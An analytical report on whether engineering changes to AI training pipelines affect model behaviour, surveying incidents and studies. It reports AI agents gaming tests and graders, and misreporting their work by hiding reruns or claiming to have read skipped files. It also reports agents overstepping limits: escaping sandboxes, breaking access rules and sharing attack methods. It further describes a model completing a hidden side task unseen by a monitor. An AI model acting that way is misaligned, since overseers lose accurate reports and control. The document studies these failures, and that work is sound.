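Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company tries to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from graders, because rewarding or punishing that text could teach the model to hide its reasoning. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the error gave the reward code access to this text. The affected episodes came from office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

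Nobody knows how much this changed the models. Anthropic considers it plausible that it affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason unseen or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In cases with a long chain of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, which could explain the increase instead.

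This error would have been easy to check for. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have been enough. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching an earlier, separate error, which exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. The author guesses that Claude's chain of thought reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but does not think these accidents are the main reason.

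Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, where messy code had built up. It also describes a problem the company caught much sooner. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers, which gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the habits appeared.

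This is the best example of a team reversing a change to a model's weights. Monitoring caught the behavior early, so the repair took only three days of training. The equivalent repair for the leaked chains of thought would have meant redoing training on several models, two of which were already in use.

By spring, staff were adding environments faster than Anthropic could check them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Every reward and environment must now follow a common specification. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for reward hacks, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments earlier, but reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

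Researchers trained a model of Claude Opus's class on 80 real training environments with known loopholes to see what it would learn. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not misbehave to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used a far higher concentration of bad environments than a normal training run, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Anthropic suspects that flaws left in its environments contributed to incidents it reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It later acknowledged that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

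All these cases confirm the first premise of the low-risk assumption, since the harm came from rewards, data and instructions. But the premise doesn't help much in deciding what to delegate. Whoever refactored OpenAI's code in 2019 was not trying to change what the model valued. To keep agents from changing a model's values, a developer would have to know which code affects those values, and the April freeze suggests that Anthropic did not fully know this about its own software.

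### Deliberate changes with side effects

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful case of testing changes one at a time, although it changed the reward and so isn't an engineering change in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update used new data, made better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

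Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18, so testing each change separately gives the right result every time. But with all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.06.

OpenAI's updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,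 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people used the faulty model even though OpenAI withdrew it quickly.

Another case lasted much longer. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

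The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. OpenAI had also reused answers written by its models as fine-tuning data, which spread the behavior to later models. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in its coding product to suppress the mentions.

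The goblin case is more informative because goblins are harmless, so nobody had a motive to hide or excuse what happened. A small preference in one reward spread beyond its intended setting and outlasted the reward. This was unusually easy to see because a single word could be counted. A slight tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to detect, since it wouldn't be tied to one word.

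Two smaller changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were meant to save time or shorten answers. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It knew from tests that results would be slightly worse, but it misjudged what users wanted and reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, after several weeks of tests had found no harm, it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction by April 20.

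### What the record leaves out

We can't tell from these cases how often engineering changes do harm. No developer publishes the number of changes that had no ill effect, which at a large company must be enormous. Companies also tend to describe harmful changes when users have complained or when they are already publishing a safety report. Conspicuous failures are therefore probably overrepresented, and a small loss of honesty that nobody measured would be missing from the list. The error that exposed chains of thought was present in the training of three models, and nothing in their behavior revealed it.

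The causes of changes in a model's behavior are often unclear. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI's coding team investigated complaints that its agent had become worse and found a combination of small problems and shifts in behavior, but no large fault.

People seem to have made most of these changes, so the cases are weak evidence about whether AI agents would make more or fewer mistakes. None of the accounts attributes the problem to agent-written code. But by spring 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company does not say who or what wrote the caching bug. AI also helped with some of the repairs. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex compared answers with and without goblins to find the reward responsible for them.

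| Change | Type | Who or what revealed it | How long it lasted | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: three serving faults, 2025 | Engineering fault | User complaints | 1 to 6 weeks | Complete on Anthropic's platform |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning, 2026 | Engineering fault | User complaints | 15 days | Complete |
| GPT-2: flipped signs, 2019 | Reward code | Researchers, after training | One training run | Not described |
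| Claude Opus 4: missing dataset, 2025 | Data code | Tests before release | Early versions only | Nearly complete, after several repairs |
| Grok: old instructions, 2025 | Instruction code | xAI, from the bot's replies | 16 hours | Complete |
| Claude: exposed chains of thought, 2026 | Reward code | Anthropic, date not given | At least three models | Code repaired, effect on models unknown |
| Mythos Preview: notes to "the reviewer", 2026 | Flawed environments | Staff, during training | 3 days of training | Rollback to a checkpoint |
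| GPT-4o: sycophancy, 2025 | Deliberate reward change | Early usage and user feedback | About 5 days | Complete |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: goblins, 2025–26 | Deliberate reward change | Users and staff | At least 5 months | Partial |
| Claude Code: lower effort, 2026 | Deliberate setting | User complaints | 34 days | Complete |
| Claude Code: shorter answers, 2026 | Deliberate instruction | Broader evaluations | 4 days | Complete |

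## What risks are added when an AI agent runs the experiments?

Human engineers also chase benchmark scores, overlook bugs and describe their own results too favorably, so the added risk comes from the ways agents differ from them. An agent can try a thousand variations in the time a person needs for ten, which makes it far more likely to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the metric. It also produces more changes than people can read, so reviewers have to rely more on its own account of the work. And a company usually runs many copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

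### Faster code that skipped the work

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite neural network operations as faster kernels for graphics chips. Sakana AI reported a median speedup of 1.34 times across 250 tasks and up to 381 times on a single operation. Outside analysts could not confirm the company's figures. Sakana then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

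The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how even an empty kernel can pass such a check. The test program computes the right answer and then frees the memory that held it. If the empty kernel's output gets the same memory, the right answer is still there, so the kernel passes and runs extremely fast because it does nothing.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured how much such loopholes could distort results. They ran a new version of their system on 200 standard tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of these are enough to distort an average. If 98% of kernels were really 1.5 times as fast and the other 2% had a false speedup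 of 80 times, the average would be about 3.1.

Better tests catch many of these tricks but don't stop agents from trying them. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of them, the agent had overridden the functions that measure time. In 67, it had saved the correct outputs during the correctness check and replayed them during the speed test.

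The most common trick, with 259 cases, was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back at the end. This matters more for the low-risk assumption than tampering with the clock, because the speedup is real and engineers often lower precision for good reasons. If such a kernel reached a training run, the team would wrongly believe the calculation still used 32 bits. One of Claude's serving faults in 2025 began with a precision mismatch that was also hard to notice.

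### Cheating on AI research tasks

METR reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, engaged in reward hacking unusually often on RE-Bench, its set of AI research engineering tasks. A participant in a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the test on one task that involved optimizing a training run. According to an AI judge, o3 cheated in all ten attempts. Telling it explicitly that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference model made no difference. Adding a threat of disqualification for cheating reduced the number to three in ten. Ten attempts are few, but the result suggests that unclear instructions were not the main problem.

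Cheating persists in newer models. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Cheating made the model's ability harder to measure, because METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

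*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger part of AI development. Each agent had a small pretrained model, one graphics chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent could choose any data and training method, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study used four pretrained models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

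The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and their developers' finished versions scored 51.1%. Agents have improved quickly since then. By August 2026, Fable 5 scored 41.8%, and Opus 5 reached 44.7% with software from the startup Intology, according to Clark in *Import AI 468*. In a variant of the test with more than 4,000 hours of chip time, Intology's system scored 51.6%, above the human baseline of 51.1%.

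An AI judge found 23 cases in which the newly tested agents had trained on test material, 12 of them in 84 runs of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 sometimes labeled its training examples as exact copies of test questions, but in one case it added "_custom" to the names of copied functions, which made the copying harder to see. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, could not get its own training to work and submitted the developer's finished model instead.

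Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because the best agent also had the most violations. But in their own results, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations, which makes this doubtful as a general rule. The number of violations evidently depends heavily on which agent is used.

During a long task, an agent may also break a rule it noted earlier. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

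Even when an agent raises a model's score on PostTrainBench without cheating, the training may make the model worse in other ways. One agent trained the model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google trained its version to be good at many things, including safety, while the agent trained for one score. PostTrainBench does not measure what the agent's version may have lost.

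### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in detail the Anthropic experiment in which agents far outperformed human researchers. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. In the main test, the models had to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

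(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, the human researchers' PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and the agents' PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments in parallel for five days. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, so the agents had to submit their predictions to a separate program that returned only a score. The agents still found ways to game the scoring. For the five questions they were least sure about, they submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right. They also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

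On two other datasets, the agents avoided the intended problem. For mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. For programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's own knowledge. Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

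Not all of the results came from gaming, since the agents' best method also worked on the mathematics and programming data after some tuning of its settings. Another method worked on mathematics but not programming. The team also tried a different method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

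### Why the best of many trials is overrated

Choosing the best random seed is a selection effect that occurs even when nobody cheats. Suppose the true effects of candidate changes to a model are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each measurement adds normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². On average, only 36% (0.09/0.25) of a measured gain is real.

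Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the test, which raises its score by 5 points without improving the model.

| Changes tried | Best measured gain without the exploit | True gain of that change | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 63% |

Trying more changes is worthwhile, since the true gain roughly doubles between the first row and the last. But the measured gain also becomes less accurate, overstating the true gain by about 1.0 points instead of 0.5. The exploit is a minor concern in a search of ten changes, but a search of 1,000 is more likely than not to find it, and if found, it will almost certainly score higher than every real improvement.

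Repeating the winning experiment with new random seeds corrects for lucky measurements. It does not expose the exploit, which would score 5 points too high every time. It also does not reveal harm to properties the score leaves out, such as how well the image classifiers designed by automated searches resist attack. Someone has to measure such properties separately.

### Reports that leave out the reruns

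In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe agents that exploited lucky measurements and mostly left this out of their reports. InnovationEval, Owen and Bye's test for Epoch AI, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper.

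Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye adjusted for this and counted only the part within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved none of the gain. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

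The reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the agents intended to mislead. The reports' individual statements were not exactly false, so a reviewer could have checked each one and still accepted a useless method. An engineering change with no real benefit can still have side effects.

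GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it seemed to know from its training data. Its report did not mention SDPO. So a higher score was again poor evidence that the agent could do what the test was meant to measure.

Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have checked something. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some files. In more than half of all runs, it skipped files without telling the user, often claiming to have read everything. When agents made such claims, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they had gone through every file. This is a particular problem for companies that use agents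 to review other agents' code.

Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review.

### Five hundred changes

Even if agents measured and reported everything honestly, making more changes would still increase the risk. Suppose a team accepts 500 changes, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a harmful side effect that nobody notices. The chance that all 500 are harmless is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one harmful side effect is about 92%. For 50 changes, it would be about 22%. A team that accepts ten times as many changes therefore needs to cut the risk per change to about a tenth to keep the overall chance the same.

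The 0.5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate, and "harmful" could mean anything from a slight loss of honesty to something much worse. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic when copies of one model make all the changes. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes one in ten of its changes harmful, and that without the blind spot none are. Each change still has a 0.5% risk, and the expected number of harmful changes is still 2.5. But the chance of any harm falls from 92% to 5%, and if there is harm, it comes from about 50 changes that share the same blind spot.

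A calculation that assumes independence therefore overstates the chance of any harm and understates the chance of a great deal of harm. It also leaves out interactions between changes. For example, three changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial, but together they made the model flatter its users.

Some evidence suggests that agents make similar choices. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, although they came from different companies and could use any method. They spent most of their effort on the data and hyperparameters. When Wen and colleagues let nine copies of Claude choose their own research directions, the copies soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own predictions. Assigning each copy a different starting direction kept the ideas varied and gave better results. It is less clear whether different starting directions would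 also make the copies overlook different things. An AI reviewer based on the same model as the agent that wrote the code could also miss the same problem.

When agents can communicate, a harmful technique that one of them discovers can spread to the others. Clark recounts that before the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents found that it could write files to a software storage system and left a note there for another agent. The agents then used the system to share passwords and methods of attack. A misaligned agent could also cause harmful side effects on purpose.

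### What agents do better than people

Agents can run checks that people often skip. Wen and colleagues found that their agents usually ran extensive *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see whether it matters, and dropped most of the parts that contributed nothing. In the later stages, scores kept rising while the methods barely grew more complicated. The agents also recorded every failed experiment, whereas human researchers seldom publish theirs.

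These records are also why there is so much evidence of agents cheating. Owen and Bye knew why Fable 5 had rerun its experiments because the agent had written down the reason. A person who repeats an experiment until it gives a good result usually leaves no such note, so the published cases may make agents look worse than people. Detecting cheating this way depends on developers keeping the agents' reasoning readable and on someone comparing it with the final reports.

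Some agents write safeguards without detailed instructions to do so. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 built a filter that removed training examples containing any of more than 70 function names that appear in the test. In another run, Claude was about to use the wrong version of a model, but it reread the instructions and corrected the mistake.

AI systems are also getting better at finding mistakes. In 2025, Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before testing them on a chip, and the models were right in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems on finding known errors in economic policy papers. The best systems found about 30% of the errors when the first reasoning models appeared, and 99% about 18 months later, in July 2026. That figure is for papers with a single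 error and does not count false alarms. The researchers also chose the error types in advance, so the test does not show how well an AI reviewer would find a side effect they had not listed.

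## Do training data and rewards matter more than engineering choices?

The low-risk assumption, in its defensible form, requires only that engineering has small side effects compared with the effects of data and rewards. James Betker (2023) went further in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, arguing that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior and that architecture, hyperparameters and optimizer only affect how efficiently training reaches that behavior. Betker had trained many generative models at OpenAI and noticed how similar the runs turned out. With enough weights and training time, image generators built on quite different principles produced the same images when trained on the same dataset.

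The post contains no measurements, but the two-weight example shows why the claim could be roughly true. The three optimizers gave different predictions for (3, 0) because the data contained only (1, 2). Suppose the developer adds (3, 0) as a second example, with the correct answer 0. Only the weights (0, 1) satisfy both w1 + 2·w2 = 2 and 3·w1 = 0. Any optimizer that fits both examples ends there, so the choice of optimizer affects only how quickly training finishes. However, a million more examples like (2, 4) would have changed nothing, because data removes the influence of engineering only for the kinds of input it covers.

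### Loss depends more on data than on design

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared Transformers of many shapes with roughly the same number of weights. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%, so a 3% reduction is equivalent to making the model about 1.5 times as large. That difference would matter to an engineer, but shape was clearly a minor factor. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions deviated much from the trend relating loss to the number of weights.

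Two models with similar loss can still differ in how easy they are to oversee. The simplified formula for opaque serial depth gives about 450 for the 6-layer model and about 3,300 for the 48-layer model at the study's context of 1,024 tokens. The 48-layer model can therefore do about seven times as much sequential reasoning without writing anything down.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared data and engineering directly in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training). For each one, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from one training setup fall on a curve:

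test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E1)^κ + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the lowest losses the setup could reach, and K and κ describe the curve's shape. A change that only speeds up training moves a model along its curve, while one that affects what the model has learned by the time it reaches a given loss puts it on a different curve.

Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model's size, context length or hyperparameters hardly moved it. Replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba also hardly moved it, even though Mamba carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back at earlier ones. The table gives the average test loss of models with about 420 million weights (lower is better).

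| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the dataset shifted the average by up to 0.87, while changing the architecture shifted it by at most 0.16. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose their data carefully and say that architectures "can be freely optimized for training efficiency". This is probably the best published support for the low-risk assumption.

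Mayilvahanan and colleagues' evidence is narrower than the advice. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on held-out text from that dataset, but on one set of science questions Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73, a much larger gap than the average suggests. They meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge, leaving only AdamW. Their tests covered knowledge and common sense, not honesty or refusal. They leave open whether models with equal losses behave alike, and they mention a method of adding layers during training that does change the curve.

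*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with two optimizers, Muon and Adam, from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. Their losses differed by a nearly constant 0.07 across batches of validation text. The gap was also nearly constant across batches when the researchers changed learning rates, momentum, schedules and weight decay. If Muon had made the model much better on some ordinary kinds of text and worse on others, the gap should have varied more.

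### Do models represent the world in the same way?

Another argument for the low-risk assumption is that networks may come to represent the world more alike as they grow and improve, even with different architectures and kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that some layer computes for it. To compare two networks, they looked at which inputs had similar representations in each. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, the agreement for that photograph is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks agreed more with each other.

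Huh and colleagues' main explanation resembles the two-weight example. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer work for many tasks than for a few. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Later studies weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more similar by chance. One reason is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and a 40-layer and a 50-layer network offer 2,000 pairs to choose from. The study shuffled the inputs to estimate how much similarity chance would produce. After correcting for this, the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbors. *What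 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures of overall and local similarity don't compare the same things.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement on neighbors was coarse. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as they enlarged the collection of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million. In a small collection, two networks may have the same nearest neighbor for an item only because the collection contains nothing closer.

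These criticisms mostly concern comparisons between images and text. The evidence for convergence is much better among language models, which is the comparison that matters when an engineer changes a language model's optimizer. Koepke and colleagues had six language models process descriptions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. Each model treated largely the same descriptions as more alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between models.

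Even so, a representation shows what a model can distinguish, not what it will do. Two models could represent a request for malware identically, and one could refuse while the other complied. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite research in which models behaved alike despite different internal representations. An interpretability tool made for one model may therefore not work on another that passes the same tests.

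### Random changes to a pretrained model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked how much the training method matters after pretraining. They added small random numbers to the weights of thousands of copies of a language model and tested each copy on a task. They then kept the best copies, typically 50, and combined their answers by vote. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of training compute.

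Chiang and colleagues had also trained networks by guessing, but only small image classifiers. Gan and Isola's method works on language models because they have already learned most of what they need in pretraining. The method failed on models without pretraining and helped very small models only a little. Gan and Isola conclude that once a model has a strong pretrained representation, it hardly matters which method a developer uses to adapt it.

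The comparison somewhat favors random guessing, because the standard methods usually gave a single answer instead of taking a vote. Some of the gains also came only from formatting. In one test on grade-school math, 19.0% of answers became correct just because the model now wrote them in the required format, while 12.3% became correct on problems it had previously gotten wrong.

In the same experiments, however, the random weight changes that most improved performance on one task tended to make the model worse at others, and this specialization increased with model size. So a pretrained model has many nearby weight settings that would raise a given score but differ in other ways. Gan and Isola suggest that these settings might also give the model different personalities, though they did not test this. If so, an agent that chose a setting by its math score could also change the model's personality.

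### Data and training method in the same misalignment experiment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that a model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start to endorse extremist politics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how this misbehavior spreads, both directly and from a teacher model to a student.

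Each teacher was a safe model fine-tuned on bad answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The student started as a copy of the safe model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts, by one of three methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student imitated the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them. For the general prompts, an AI judge removed visibly misaligned teacher answers before training.

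The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training method | General prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Replacing the general prompts with math problems lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 32 to 43 percentage points, even though there were six times as many math problems. Changing the method changed the rate by at most 14 points. Data mattered about three times as much as method here, but 14 points is still twice the original model's rate.

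The choice of teacher also had a large effect. Using Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues had one model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. Replacing a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring with one misaligned on sports summaries lowered the student's rate by 35 to 40 points. Changing which model wrote the answers changed the rate by only 1 to 4 points. The teacher's role in distillation is similar to a grader's, so this supports the premise that values come from data and rewards. But the teacher may be just a file name in the training code, and an engineer or an agent could easily change it for speed.

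Askin and colleagues also found that this kind of damage was easy to repair. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers usually brought its misalignment rate close to zero, even when the answers dealt with a different kind of request. This supports the premise that people can undo bad changes if they notice them.

However, the experiment did not test the settings that engineers change most often. Every model was a Transformer. Askin and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported only the best run, which removed the learning rate as a source of variation. The three-to-one ratio also depends on how much the alternatives differed. Few developers would confuse general prompts with math problems, so a more ordinary change of data might have had a smaller effect.

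Two other studies provide similar evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of text about AI in their models' pretraining data. In models with 6.9 billion weights, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of this effect persisted after later training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared ways of training models on people's preferences. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Replacing DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with the reinforcement learning method PPO improved results by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains.

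### What average results leave out

The evidence for convergence in loss or representation doesn't rule out large differences on rare inputs. Suppose one validation token in 100,000 belongs to a proper refusal of a dangerous request, and a new optimizer raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The model now gives each of them about 1/150 of its former probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005. Nobody would notice that increase next to a gap of 0.07 between Muon and Adam.

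Some evidence suggests that optimizers differ in how well they learn rare content. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon and Adam both learned frequent facts well but Muon learned rare ones better. This fits how Muon works, since it strengthens weak patterns as fast as strong ones. In their language-model runs, Muon also reached a clearly lower loss than Adam after the same number of steps, so part of its advantage may be faster training. Remembering rare facts better is usually useful, but it might also lead a model to remember dangerous information that a data filter missed.

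Optimizers may also differ on unfamiliar text. *OptiSelect* (2026) varied both the optimizer and the method of selecting data. The optimizer AdEMAMix had the best accuracy on tasks close to the training data, while AdamW was best on tasks further from it. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) traced a path of intermediate weight settings between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. Models along the path did slightly worse than the weighted average of the two endpoints on familiar text, but better on unfamiliar text. This hints that the two optimizers found different solutions. Neither study measured conduct.

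With enough test questions, researchers can detect differences too small to matter. An effect of a tenth of a point deserves less attention than a dataset that changes misalignment scores by 36 points. To show that an optimizer matters for alignment, researchers would have to measure its effect on a model's behavior and compare it with the effect of a realistic change in data.

### Which changes are better supported?

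The evidence favors the low-risk assumption for ordinary pretraining changes within well-tested ranges, such as trading some depth for width at a fixed size, or adjusting AdamW's learning rate within the tenfold range that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. These changes had little effect on what models learned at a given loss, and developers train for good conduct afterward. The assumption is less safe for fine-tuning a finished chat model, where higher learning rates and smaller batches weakened refusals.

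The evidence on new optimizers is mixed. The nearly constant gap between Muon and Adam is reassuring about ordinary text, and the most worrying results come from tiny networks. But researchers have compared the two optimizers mainly by loss and accuracy, so their effects on large models' behavior are largely unknown.

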